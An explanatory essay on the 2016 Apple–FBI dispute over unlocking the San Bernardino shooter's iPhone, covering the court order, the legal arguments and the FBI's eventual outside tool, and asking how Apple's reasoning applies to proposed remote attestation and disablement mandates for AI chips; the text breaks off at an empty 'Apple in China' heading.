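# The Apple–FBI Encryption Dispute and Whether Its Reasoning Applies to AI Chipmakers

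## The San Bernardino case: what the FBI asked for and how it ended

The Apple–FBI encryption dispute of February and March 2016 was over whether a United States court could make Apple write software to help the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) unlock an iPhone. One of the two attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help, but Apple refused. The government dropped the case about six weeks later, when an outside firm found another way to unlock the phone.

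The case is a well-known example of compelled assistance, a legal demand that a company help the state reach data or control a product, beyond handing over records it already holds. Its arguments have since been applied to AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Chipmakers now face proposals that these chips should prove their identity, location or software to a remote party (remote attestation), or that someone should be able to stop them remotely (disablement). How far Apple's reasons for refusing apply to such chips depends on exactly what the FBI wanted in 2016 and why only Apple could supply it.

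### The attack and the phone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino, many of them Farook's coworkers. Both attackers died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) put the number of wounded at 22 and cited a post made that morning, on a Facebook page associated with Malik, that pledged allegiance to the leader of the Islamic State.

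The next day, agents with a search warrant found an iPhone 5c in a black Lexus that Farook had used. It was a work phone that belonged to his employer, the county's Department of Public Health. The department consented to the search, and Farook had signed a policy allowing it to search any of its devices at any time. Because Farook was dead and the department wanted the phone opened, the dispute was almost entirely about Apple's duties and other people's phones.

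The FBI already had the carrier's call records, which showed that Farook and Malik had been in contact through the phone between July and November 2015. It also had several iCloud backups, which showed that Farook had communicated with people he later killed. But the last backup dated from 19 October, about six weeks before the attack. Christopher Pluhar, the FBI agent whose sworn declaration accompanied the application, noted that the earlier backups had been almost weekly. He inferred that Farook might have switched the feature off, and that messages from the final weeks might exist only on the phone.

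Another possible source was a new iCloud backup, which an iPhone can make on its own and which Apple could have handed over as it had the earlier ones. In a footnote to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), prosecutors explained that the county had remotely reset the iCloud password in the hours after the attack, hoping to get at some of the data, and that this prevented any new automatic backup. They also rejected three other ideas that the FBI and Apple had discussed, because call records held too little, no computer had ever been paired with the phone, and the old backups stopped in October.

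### How a four- or six-digit code protected the data

An iPhone of this kind encrypts its files, and decrypting them requires both the user's passcode and a 256-bit key that Apple's manufacturing process fuses into the individual phone. When someone types a passcode, the phone combines it with the key in a long calculation, and only the correct passcode yields readable files. Because the key stays in the phone, copying the encrypted data to a faster computer and guessing passcodes there is of little use, and the guesses have to go through the phone itself.

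A numeric passcode is a weak secret. Four digits allow 10,000 codes and six digits allow 1,000,000, and a computer could run through either set quickly. Apple's protection lay in three limits on guessing, none of which is encryption in the strict sense:

- An optional setting destroys the phone's encryption keys after ten wrong guesses in a row. The scrambled files remain, but nobody can read them again.
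- The software imposes growing delays. By Pluhar's account the first four wrong guesses cost nothing, the fifth costs a minute, the sixth five minutes, the seventh and eighth fifteen minutes each, and the ninth an hour.
- A person has to type each guess on the screen.

Nobody can tell from the outside whether the erase setting is on, but the FBI had good reason to think it was. The county had handed the phone over with the setting enabled, and the October backup showed it still enabled. Ten guesses cover one in a thousand four-digit codes, or one in a hundred thousand six-digit codes. An agent who used all ten would have waited 96 minutes in total and then, almost certainly, destroyed the evidence.

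We can estimate the effect of each limit by assuming that the phone's hardware needs 80 milliseconds to test one guess, a figure commonly cited for iPhones of the period. We also assume that a patient typist needs five seconds per code and that, without the erase setting, the one-hour delay would apply to every further guess.

| Conditions (erase setting off) | All 10,000 four-digit codes | All 1,000,000 six-digit codes |
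|---|---|---|
| One-hour delay after each guess | about 14 months | about 114 years |
| No delays, typing by hand | about 14 hours | about 58 days without a break |
| No delays, electronic entry at 80 ms | 13 minutes 20 seconds | about 22 hours |

On average the right code turns up halfway through, so the times in the last row shrink to about seven minutes and eleven hours. With the limits gone, the encryption on Farook's phone was worth a day at most. (A long passcode of letters and digits would have been another matter, but prosecutors described this one as numeric.)

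### What the order required

On 16 February 2016, prosecutors applied for an order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed it the same day. Apple had no chance to argue first, which is usual for such applications during an investigation. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) is three pages long, and its main part lists three functions that match the three limits.

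The judge ordered Apple to bypass or disable the erase setting, whether or not Farook had turned it on. This function mattered most, because without it every guess put the data at risk. Apple also had to let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or another channel. This meant adding a new way to enter passcodes, while the other two changes only removed obstacles. Finally, the phone's software could add no deliberate delay between guesses beyond what the hardware imposed, which left the hardware's 80 milliseconds in place.

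Under Pym's order, the FBI would guess the passcode, and Apple did not have to find it or decrypt anything. Pym suggested that Apple write a special version of the iPhone's start-up software that would load into the phone's temporary memory and disappear when the power went off. This would preserve evidence by leaving the installed operating system and Farook's files unchanged. Apple was to write the phone's unique identifier into the software so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could load the software on its own premises and give the FBI only a remote connection for sending guesses, so the software would never have to leave Apple's possession. It could also use a different method if the government agreed, and it was to tell the government the reasonable cost of the work. Apple had five business days to object if it thought the order was unreasonably burdensome.

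The FBI could not simply write the program itself, because Farook's iPhone would not load system software that Apple had not signed. Apple signs its system software and firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware) with a secret number called a signing key. The phone can check a signature but cannot create one. When it is turned on, it checks each stage of the start-up process for tampering, a sequence engineers call a chain of trust. Prosecutors added that Apple also kept to itself the source code that anyone would need to modify the system.

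Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, accepted the FBI's description of the process as fundamentally accurate and objected only to any hint that Apple had done something peculiar. He did so in a sworn statement that Apple filed in March together with Hanna's *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (2016), a lawyer's list of exhibits. He wrote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had endorsed the same approach in 2012, and that more than a billion computers, servers and other devices contained a comparable security chip. His point applies well beyond phones. If only a product's maker can sign its software, the maker is the only party that a government can usefully order to change it.

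Apple's signature would have only partly limited the danger of the program. If someone had stolen the program and changed the identifier to match a second phone, the change would have invalidated the signature and the second phone would have rejected the program. That supports the government's claim that the order concerned one phone. But Apple could have signed a version for a second phone with very little extra work, and a court could have ordered it to.

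### Six weeks in court

Before responding in court, Apple published *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), dated the same day as the order. In it, chief executive Tim Cook wrote that Apple had already given the FBI the data in its possession and made engineers available to advise, but that the FBI was now asking for "something we consider too dangerous to create". Cook called it a backdoor, a way into a product that bypasses its normal protections, and compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. He argued that if a court could order this, it could later order Apple to build software that intercepts messages or turns on a phone's microphone.

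Prosecutors filed the motion to compel on 19 February, before the five days had run out, on the ground that Cook's letter had made Apple's refusal plain. They denied that the order created a backdoor, pointing out that Apple could keep the software throughout and destroy it afterwards. They also stressed that Apple had routinely taken data off locked phones running older versions of the operating system, without the passcode, for investigators who brought a warrant and an All Writs Act order. They attributed its refusal this time to its "business model and public brand marketing strategy".

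That account is accurate about the past but omits a difference between the older phones and Farook's. Apple already had the ability it used on the older phones, but for Farook's it would have had to write and sign a program that removed protections it had since added. The court would have had to decide whether that difference should count in law, which was one of the main questions in the case.

Apple filed a motion to vacate the order on 25 February. It accused the government of seeking "dangerous power" through the courts and violating Apple's constitutional rights, as Tucker and Abdollah (2016) reported in *Apple asks judge to vacate order on locked iPhone*. According to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), the company estimated that complying would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, warned that more orders would follow, and asked that citizens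 settle the matter through the democratic process. In March, technology companies including Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo filed briefs supporting Apple.

The U.S. Department of Justice made its final argument on 10 March in the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016). Prosecutors called the order "modest" and said it would produce a narrow piece of software for one iPhone, kept inside Apple's headquarters. They called talk of network security and backdoors "a diversion" and repeated the claim their case depended on, that "Apple alone can remove those barriers".

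Apple filed its reply on 15 March, with a hearing set for 22 March. On 21 March the government asked the court to delay the hearing because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone. A week later the government reported that it had accessed the data and no longer needed Apple's help, and the hearing never took place. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, a case summary with the court's docket, records these events.

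On 29 March Pym cancelled her original order. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's one-page *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) also denied both sides' motions as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The only decision against Apple was the original order, which Pym had signed after hearing only from the government. No court ruled on the merits, and neither Apple nor the government can claim the case as a precedent.

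### How hard the FBI had looked

Two years later, the claim about Apple's unique position turned out to have been weaker than the court knew. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official during the case, had become worried that some of the bureau's technical staff might have had a way into the phone and kept quiet about it. If so, she and the FBI's director, James Comey, would have misinformed Congress. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General investigated and published its findings in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018).

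The inspector general cleared the FBI on the main charge. Nobody at the bureau could open the phone when Comey testified on 9 February and 1 March, or when prosecutors first went to court, so the statements were accurate when made. The inspector general was more critical of the bureau's search for other ways to open the phone. The Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which mainly helps with evidence in criminal cases, led that effort. The Remote Operations Unit, part of the same division, had tools for breaking into computers and worked closely with outside vendors. Its chief told the investigators that nobody had asked him for help. He believed that a long-standing policy drew a "line in the sand" against using classified national security techniques in criminal cases.

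That changed at a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the application, when another official appealed for any kind of solution. The Remote Operations chief then began calling vendors. He already knew that one of them was almost 90 percent of the way to a method for this phone model and operating system but had put the work aside for other projects, and he asked it to finish. The vendor did so in under five weeks. It came forward on 16 March, the day after Apple's final filing, and demonstrated the technique to FBI leaders on 20 March.

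Pluhar had sworn on 16 February that neither the government nor Apple knew of any other means of access, and he had relied heavily on the cryptographic unit for that claim. The unit had asked colleagues only what they already had, and had not asked them to check with their vendors. Its chief admitted he was frustrated when the tool turned up, because the case against Apple could no longer go forward. He recalled asking his counterpart, "Why did you do that for?" Hess described the phone as the "poster child" for the FBI's wider complaint that encryption was shutting investigators out. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reported that the bureau had hoped the case would help it win the broader fight over encryption.

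None of this proves that the FBI went to court in bad faith. Witnesses contradicted one another, and a section chief produced a December 2015 note that he thought suggested he had raised the phone with his units early on. The FBI also disputed the timing, saying that the vendor had finished the tool on its own initiative and that the bureau had not caused any delay. The inspector general found this inconsistent with the Remote Operations chief's account, and also thought it irrelevant, because the bureau's leaders and prosecutors should have known how close the vendor was before they decided to take Apple to court. This seems right, since a judge who had heard that a working tool might be weeks away could well have asked the government to wait.

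### The tool, its price and what the phone held

The FBI never named the vendor. For years, press rumours named Cellebrite, an established phone-cracking company, without good evidence. In April 2021 the Washington Post identified Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm that builds hacking tools for governments, and named one of its researchers, David Wang, as the developer. Vice's *Hacking Startup 'Azimuth Security' Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone* confirmed the firm's role through its own anonymous source, who also knew that the tool was called Condor. The FBI and the firm did not comment, so the attribution rests on journalists' sources, though two outlets reported it separately.

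Condor worked without Apple's signing key. It combined several flaws in the phone's software, including one in open-source code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, according to iTnews' account of the Post's story, *Australian cyber security consultancy reportedly helped unlock San Bernardino iPhone*. The method stopped working within months. Such a tool works only as long as the flaws remain, whereas a maker that holds the signing key can keep signing new software of the kind the FBI had asked Apple for.

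The price of the hacking tool is uncertain within a fairly narrow range. In April 2016 Comey said the FBI had paid more than he would earn in the seven years and four months left in his job, which is more than $1.3 million at a salary of around $185,000 (WGBH, 2016). A week later, Fortune (2016) reported that several government sources put the price below $1 million and said the FBI could use the technique on other iPhone 5c models running the same system at no further charge. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the FBI, mentioned $900,000 at a hearing in May 2017. *Sen. Feinstein cites fee she says FBI paid for hacking tool* (Tucker, 2017) notes that her spokesman would not say whether she was estimating or repeating a briefing, and the FBI treated the number as classified. Comey's remark may have been a loose joke about his pay, and a price a little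 under $1 million fits the other two accounts.

Comey said the money was "worth it". However, the Los Angeles Times reported that the phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, and Vice reported that the FBI found no messages or contacts it had not already known about. A negative result has some value to investigators who need to know whether anyone else was involved. There had been a hint from the start that the phone would hold nothing about the plot. The work phone was intact in the car, but Pluhar said in his declaration that he had examined two of Farook's other mobile devices, which someone had destroyed and thrown into a dumpster behind the house.

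## What the law can make a vendor do

The San Bernardino case ended before any judge had heard both sides and decided whether the law could make Apple write the FBI's program. Whether the law can make a company help depends on what kind of help a government wants and where it gets the power to demand it. There are at least five kinds of demand, and a company's duties differ a good deal among them.

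| Demand | Example | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over data the company holds | Apple gave the FBI Farook's iCloud backups | A search warrant |
| Use an ability the company already has | Apple took data off locked phones that ran older software | A warrant and a further court order |
| Write something new | The 2016 order told Apple to write and sign software that removed the limits on guessing | The same, though Apple denied that the law went this far |
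| Design every future product with a capability | A 1994 US law makes phone carriers build networks that police can tap | A statute |
| Accept a capability as a condition of an export licence | From the end of 1996 the US let companies export stronger encryption if they committed to building in a way to recover the keys | Export-control law |

All of these except handing over stored data are forms of compelled assistance. The 2016 order required more than Apple's earlier help had, because Apple would first have to write the program, but prosecutors played this down. In its February motion, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that Apple "retains the technical ability to comply" and that modifying an operating system is no great burden for a company that writes code as its regular business.

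Design mandates and export conditions cover a whole product line before any units are sold, and the government does not have to suspect any particular buyer of wrongdoing. (A British technical capability notice can impose a similar duty in secret.) Chipmakers mostly face demands like these, whereas the 2016 order concerned a single phone in a criminal investigation.

### The All Writs Act and the telephone company

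No statute required phone makers to help investigators get past a passcode, so prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act. Its main provision lets federal courts issue all writs, or formal orders, that are "necessary or appropriate" in aid of their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" (Lowell Milken Institute, *All Writs Act Handout*, 2016).

Judges use the All Writs Act to fill gaps in statutes. Apple's 15 March reply (Apple, 2016) gives an example from an earlier case. A statute lets a court summon a prisoner as a witness but doesn't specify where the prisoner should sleep if the testimony takes two days. The Act lets the judge decide. Apple and the government disagreed over how large a gap a judge may fill.

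The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). FBI agents investigating a gambling operation had a court's permission to use a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled on a line. The telephone company agreed to give them the information they needed to install it, but refused to lease them a line that would let them install it without alerting the suspects. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to help, by five votes to four. The majority considered how far removed the company was from the matter, how much the order burdened it, and how necessary its help was.

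### Closeness

New York Telephone was a regulated public utility whose lines the suspects were using, while Apple had sold a phone to Farook's employer. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in March that Apple remained connected to the phone after the sale. Apple licensed the software rather than selling it, used its signing key to control what the phone would run, and had exchanged data with the phone as recently as the October backup. Prosecutors thought Apple was more closely connected to the investigators' problem than the telephone company had been, because Apple had designed its software to keep investigators out. They also cited orders against businesses other than utilities, including a credit card company and a landlord.

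Apple replied that it did not own the phone, had no existing way into it and had no connection with the crime, which was already over. In the credit card and landlord cases, by contrast, investigators were looking for fugitives who might still be using the card or might return to the building. Apple added that if a software licence and regular updates were enough of a connection, a manufacturer would remain tied to every customer indefinitely.

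Apple had only a remote connection to the crime but a close connection to the means of access. The telephone company in the 1977 case was closely connected to both, so that decision does not settle which connection matters. A court could reasonably have ruled either way on Apple.

### Burden

The U.S. Department of Justice compared Apple's estimate of a few weeks' work for a small team with the company's more than 100,000 employees and over $200 billion in annual revenue, and offered to pay reasonable costs. It also relied on a precedent that bound the California court. In 1980 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an order requiring the telephone company Mountain Bell to program twelve computers to trace calls. Prosecutors argued that the ruling proved a judge may order a company to write code.

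Apple found that the programming in the Mountain Bell case had consisted of a technician typing instructions on a teletypewriter, and that in a similar case from 1979 the job took less than a minute. The companies already traced calls for their own purposes, and the Mountain Bell judges had called their holding "a narrow one". This was a good answer, and it supports the claim in Apple's February motion, quoted by Techdirt, that "no court has ever authorized what the government now seeks".

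The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a burden. In 1977 the Supreme Court remarked that pen registers were not offensive to the telephone company, which used them to detect fraud. Prosecutors argued that programming in general is not offensive to Apple either. Apple replied that it had never built a tool like the one the FBI wanted and would find doing so offensive. Apple had the better reading, because the Court was discussing the particular help that investigators had requested.

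Prosecutors had a stronger argument about future orders. They argued that a judge should count only the burden of the current order, and noted that the 1977 Court had plainly expected more pen register orders but had not counted their combined burden. Apple cited a 1979 case in which the Ninth Circuit refused to order a lumber company to let its sawmill workers wear safety inspectors' monitoring devices, partly because the devices could cause accidents. That decision does allow a court to weigh risks as well as labor costs. But the danger there was immediate and fell on the company's own workers, while Apple was mostly worried about harm to its customers from later orders or a stolen tool. If a court had refused to count that harm, a few weeks of paid engineering would have been a light burden for a company of Apple's size.

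### Necessity

Prosecutors argued that the FBI could not run software on the phone without Apple's signature. Apple replied that in 1977 the Supreme Court had seen "no conceivable way" to carry out the surveillance without the telephone company, and that the FBI had not shown Apple's help was equally necessary. Apple noted that the government claimed it had no duty to ask its other agencies for help. It also quoted Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, who said every expert he knew believed the National Security Agency could open the phone.

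The U.S. Department of Justice replied that nobody had searched the whole federal government for alternatives in 1977 either, and that the Act covers "appropriate" orders as well as "necessary" ones. This is a plausible reading of the law, but eleven days later the government told the court that an outside party might be able to open the phone, which undercut its claim that it needed Apple's help. Of the three factors, necessity was the one where events most clearly favoured Apple.

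### The Brooklyn ruling

On 29 February, while both sides were preparing for the California hearing, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in New York decided a similar case, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016). After hearing from Apple as well as the government, he refused to make Apple unlock the phone of Jun Feng, a methamphetamine dealer.

Drug enforcement agents had taken Feng's iPhone 5s from his home in Queens in June 2014 but waited more than a year before seeking a warrant to search it. The phone ran an older operating system that Apple could bypass. Apple had done so for the government at least 70 times, and it supplied technical wording for the proposed order. Apple objected only after Orenstein questioned whether the Act allowed such an order and asked for the company's views. Feng pleaded guilty in October 2015, but the government still wanted to search the phone, saying it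 was looking for his customers and suppliers. By the time of the ruling, Apple and the government were disputing a dozen such requests.

The government argued that the Act lets a judge order anything reasonable that Congress has not prohibited. Orenstein thought this reading made the phrase "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" redundant. He imagined the president sending Congress a bill authorising exactly this kind of order, and every member voting against it on grounds of privacy and data security. On the government's reading, a judge could issue the order the next day, because Congress had only rejected the power and had not banned it. Orenstein called that result absurd and doubted that it was constitutional, since it would let courts give the executive powers that the legislature had withheld.

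Orenstein argued that Congress had considered the matter and declined to legislate. The FBI had briefed members in 2009 on its difficulty reading encrypted data, and committees had held hearings. On 8 October 2015, the day prosecutors filed the Feng application, the FBI's director told a Senate committee that the administration would not seek legislation for the time being. Both sides also cited the 1994 wiretap law. Orenstein thought it was a close call whether that law and related statutes already prohibited the order.

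Orenstein's argument from what Congress had declined to enact is open to an objection, because the record he relied on also includes three 2015 bills that would have forbidden orders of this kind, and Congress did not pass them. The U.S. Department of Justice cited a 1966 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to treat unpassed bills as a reason to narrow courts' powers under the Act. Orenstein agreed that a judge can infer little from silence alone, but he thought that years of hearings and proposals amounted to more than silence. His hypothetical unanimous vote makes a strong case, but the actual history was much less clear.

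He added that all three of the 1977 factors favoured Apple. He considered Apple too far removed from the crime because Feng had sold methamphetamine, not Apple's software. He also said that Apple was not thwarting the search by declining to help with it.

The ruling has little authority as precedent. A magistrate judge's decision binds no other court, and no higher court considered the reasoning. The government asked a district judge to review the ruling on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, but in April someone gave investigators the passcode and the government withdrew its request. Orenstein cited the Mountain Bell decision in a footnote, as a case no different from the pen register case, although prosecutors in California complained that he had not mentioned it.

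The ruling does help Apple in one respect. Orenstein refused to make the company use an ability it already had, so his reasoning would apply with more force to an order to create a new one. He noted that the Brooklyn prosecutors had assured him they were not asking Apple to develop any capability it lacked. Four months after that assurance, their colleagues in California asked for an order requiring Apple to do so.

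### Is compelled code compelled speech?

Apple also made constitutional arguments, which would matter even if the Act did cover the order. The main one relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it. Apple argued that writing software is protected expression, so forcing the company to write it would be "compelled speech and viewpoint discrimination" (February motion, quoted in AFP's *Apple's legal arguments*, 2016).

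Apple argued that the order would compel it to speak. Courts had accepted that computer code can be speech, and engineers choose the language, structure and method when they write it. Apple had taken a public position on privacy when it designed the iPhone's protections, and the order would make it write code expressing the opposite view. Apple would also have to sign the code, which it described as endorsing something it thought dangerous. Courts normally apply their strictest test to compelled speech. Apple warned that without such a limit, the state could make an artist paint a poster for any permissible purpose.

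The U.S. Department of Justice answered that the order concerned what the program did, and that Apple could put any message it liked in the code, which nobody outside the company would read. Prosecutors relied on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold funds from universities whose law schools turned away military recruiters. The Court reasoned that any speech involved, such as emails announcing a recruiter's visit, was incidental to conduct. Prosecutors also pointed out that courts compel speech every day when they make witnesses testify.

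Apple tried to confine *Rumsfeld* to conditions on federal funding, but that distinction is hard to sustain because the Court had reasoned that Congress could have imposed the recruiting rule directly. Both sides also quoted the same 2001 appeals decision about DVD-copying software, Apple for the holding that code is speech and prosecutors for the holding that what code does when it runs is not. The prosecutors' holding fits the San Bernardino program better, because the FBI wanted a phone that would accept unlimited guesses and had no interest in what Apple expressed in the code. The signature is a weaker example of speech than the word suggests, since it serves to make a phone accept the software. The government had the stronger argument, but Apple might still have persuaded a judge, because no court had faced an order to write a whole new program.

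Apple's remaining claim was that forcing its engineers to spend weeks on work that went against their values would violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Prosecutors replied that no precedent recognises a right not to develop source code, and Apple cited none that came close to doing so.

### When the rule comes from Congress

Apple mainly argued that no law authorised the order. A chipmaker could not use that argument against a statute such as the proposed Chip Security Act, which concerns location checks on exported chips. The 1977 factors limit what judges can order under the All Writs Act, but Congress does not have to satisfy them when it writes a law. Apple also argued that Congress should decide the question, so quoting its brief against a statute would support the government's side.

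Some of the argument would still apply if an agency acted alone. Suppose the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of AI chips, required remote attestation while a bill on the subject was pending in Congress. A chipmaker could argue, much as Orenstein did, that the department was taking a power Congress had not given it. Since 2024 federal courts have had to decide for themselves what an agency's statute means instead of deferring to the agency. But the main export-control law, passed in 2018, gives the department broad power over licences and exempts most licensing decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. An attestation requirement attached to an export licence would therefore probably survive a legal challenge. A rule for chips sold inside the United States would need a different legal basis.

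A mandate would also change what courts could order afterwards. If every chip could be disabled remotely, a prosecutor with a warrant could ask a judge to order the company to disable a particular chip. The company could no longer reply that the tool did not exist. It would have continuing control over the chip, the work might take minutes, and nobody else would hold the signing key, so all three of the 1977 factors would favour the order. Apple was in a strong position in 2016 largely because it had designed its phones so that it no longer had a ready way in, a choice that a design mandate would deny chipmakers.

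Congress cannot legislate away the constitutional objections, but most of them look weak. If a rule about what a product must do became compelled speech whenever engineers had to write code to comply, much of the safety regulation of cars and aircraft would be open to challenge. Remote attestation looks a little more like speech because the chip sends out a signed statement, but that statement would be factual, and a regulator might be its only reader. The U.S. Department of Justice cited a 2011 decision in which an appeals court saw less of a constitutional problem with compelled statements when a government commission is the only audience.

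The encryption cases of the 1990s offer chipmakers slightly more hope. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that export licensing of encryption source code unconstitutionally restrained speech, but the full court withdrew the opinion for rehearing and never replaced it. A judge in Washington, D.C., had earlier upheld similar controls. Both cases involved people who wanted to publish code, which is quite different from a company that does not want to add a function to a chip.

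A due process argument would help a chipmaker even less than it helped Apple. Apple quoted Chief Justice John Roberts's warning against a government that regulates "what we do not do". A company that exports chips is already doing something, and it can avoid the duty by not exporting them. In a 1904 case about tea imports, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The argument would be somewhat stronger if a mandate covered chips already in use, because the maker would have to write new firmware for products it had sold under different rules.

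Chip owners would have better arguments than chipmakers. Fourth Amendment rights against searches are personal, so a chipmaker could not assert its customers' privacy rights, just as prosecutors said Apple could not assert Farook's. An American cloud company could object that reports from its chips amounted to a search without a warrant. It would probably lose if the chips reported only their location. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring truckers to carry devices that log their hours and position, because trucking is a closely regulated industry. Reports on what a customer was computing would reveal far more, and the trucking decision would help the government less in defending them.

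Disablement raises the most serious objection, because it can deprive an owner of working property. Due process normally entitles the owner to notice and a hearing, either before the government acts or soon afterwards. A buyer who accepted remote shutdown as a term of sale would have a weaker complaint, and a foreign buyer with chips abroad might have no constitutional claim at all. But an American company whose data centre was shut down because of a mistaken report of diversion would have a serious claim, and Congress would be wise to include a quick appeal in any law allowing disablement.

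## The argument that every government will ask

A new statute would remove most of Apple's legal arguments. It would not remove Apple's main political argument, which is about what other governments do once a company has given access to one of them. Apple made this argument both in court and before Congress, and it has four premises:

1. Once the tool exists, other American prosecutors will demand it. Apple's February motion, whose introduction appears in BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016), predicted that it would be "a matter of days before some other prosecutor" asked for a similar order.
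2. Foreign governments will learn of the tool and demand it too. The motion called this "only a matter of time".
3. A company that has complied once has no principled ground for refusing the next request. The motion argued that "no legal principle would limit the use of this technology" to terrorism cases. Bruce Sewell, Apple's general counsel, made the same point about foreign requests. He told a House committee that being forced to compromise at home would leave Apple's position abroad "substantially weakened", according to MacRumors' *At Congressional Hearing Apple Says 'The World is Watching' iPhone Unlocking Battle* (2016).
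4. Some of those governments will use the tool for repression. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, called such access for any country's government "too dangerous to allow", in a sworn statement that Apple filed with Hanna's list of exhibits. The US government (2016) summed up Apple's fear as having to "help totalitarian regimes suppress dissidents around the globe".

Apple concluded that it had to refuse the FBI. That follows only if helping the FBI would have made later demands from foreign governments more likely or harder to refuse. If those governments would have asked anyway, and Apple would have given them the same answer whether or not it had helped the FBI, then refusing the FBI protected nobody abroad.

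### Other American prosecutors

Federal prosecutors in California described their order as covering a single phone, but state and local prosecutors had many more they wanted opened. In *Written Testimony of New York County District Attorney Cyrus R. Vance, Jr*, Vance (2016) told the House that his Manhattan office was locked out of 175 Apple devices, up from 111 the previous November. Those devices made up a quarter of the Apple devices his laboratory had received since late 2014, and the share had risen to about half in recent months. The investigations ranged from attempted murder and child abuse to identity theft. Vance also gave figures for three other places, and Apple's motion added Sacramento.

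| Office | Locked devices | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 175 | September 2014 to March 2016 |
| Harris County, Texas | more than 100 | 2015 |
| Sacramento, California | "well over 100" | up to February 2016 |
| Connecticut's state forensic laboratory | 46 | not given |
| Cook County, Illinois | 30 | two months in early 2016 |

These five offices had come across at least 450 locked devices between them. Apple's engineer Neuenschwander estimated that, once the program existed, adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably take only minutes. At ten minutes each, one engineer could have adapted it to 450 phones of the same model in about two weeks. With so little work needed, prosecutors would have had good reason to ask Apple for help with each phone.

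Comey told a hearing of the US House of Representatives on 1 March that the FBI had "a lot" of phones it could not open, and that for phones in the same circumstances, "sure, you could ask for the same relief". He said the method would work on another iPhone 5c with the same operating system, but he believed it would not work on newer models. Apple's March brief quoted another of his answers, that the bureau would "of course" return to the courts in future cases.

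Apple also cited the applications pending in other courts. These are weaker evidence than Comey's admission because some involved phones, like Jun Feng's in Brooklyn, that Apple could open without writing new software.

Later events also support the prediction. In January 2020 Attorney General William Barr publicly pressed Apple to help unlock two iPhones belonging to a gunman who had killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Apple handed over iCloud data but would not build an unlocking tool, and by May the FBI had got into the phones without one from Apple. Police also used commercially sold unlocking tools outside terrorism cases. Upturn, a research group in Washington, found in 2020 that more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought such tools from private firms, and that some used them in cases as minor as shoplifting.

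So Apple was almost certainly right that other prosecutors would follow. Vance did not think this counted against the order. He wanted phone makers to keep the ability to open any phone when a judge ordered it, and he considered the warrant requirement the best protection against abuse. Someone who shares his confidence in warrants can accept Apple's prediction and still support the order.

### Laws that came without an American precedent

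Sewell told the House that no other country had yet made a similar demand, but that if Apple lost, it would be "a hot minute" before others did. Governments made demands even though Apple did not lose.

The British government published its draft Investigatory Powers Bill in November 2015, a month before the San Bernardino shooting. The bill allowed ministers to give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep or build the ability to give the state access to data. This expanded a narrower power from 2000. Apple objected to the bill in December 2015, two months before its dispute with the FBI became public, and Parliament passed the law in November 2016.

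Australia passed its own law in December 2018, after its government had announced that it would follow the British model. The law created three instruments:

- A technical assistance request asks a company for voluntary help.
- A technical assistance notice compels a company to use an ability it already has.
- A technical capability notice can compel a company to build a new ability.

The Australian law forbids the government from demanding a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. It allows a weakness that a company introduces selectively, into technology connected with a particular person. Apple called the draft law "dangerously ambiguous". The program the FBI wanted from Apple might well have been lawful under the law's test, since Apple was to write one phone's identifier into it. In the law's first years, Australian agencies relied almost entirely on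 voluntary requests, so the power to make companies build new capabilities has had little public testing.

Other governments have since moved in the same direction. In June 2025 the Canadian government introduced a bill that would have let ministers order electronic service providers to build and maintain access capabilities, with an exception for systemic vulnerabilities. That month the European Commission published a roadmap for lawful access to data and planned another on encryption for 2026. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one member state demand stored data directly from a provider in another. It is much milder than the British and Australian laws because it does not oblige providers to decrypt anything.

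All this supports Apple's forecast that more governments would ask. It does not show that an American order would have caused the requests, because these governments made theirs without one. Privacy International and Human Rights Watch had warned the California court about the order's international effects. According to Privacy International's *Apple v FBI*, their brief described what other countries were already seeking. Those existing efforts make the prospect of foreign demands more credible, but they also make the American case seem less important to them. Still, governments copy one another, as Australia copied Britain, so an American order might have given them another model.

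### Apple in China

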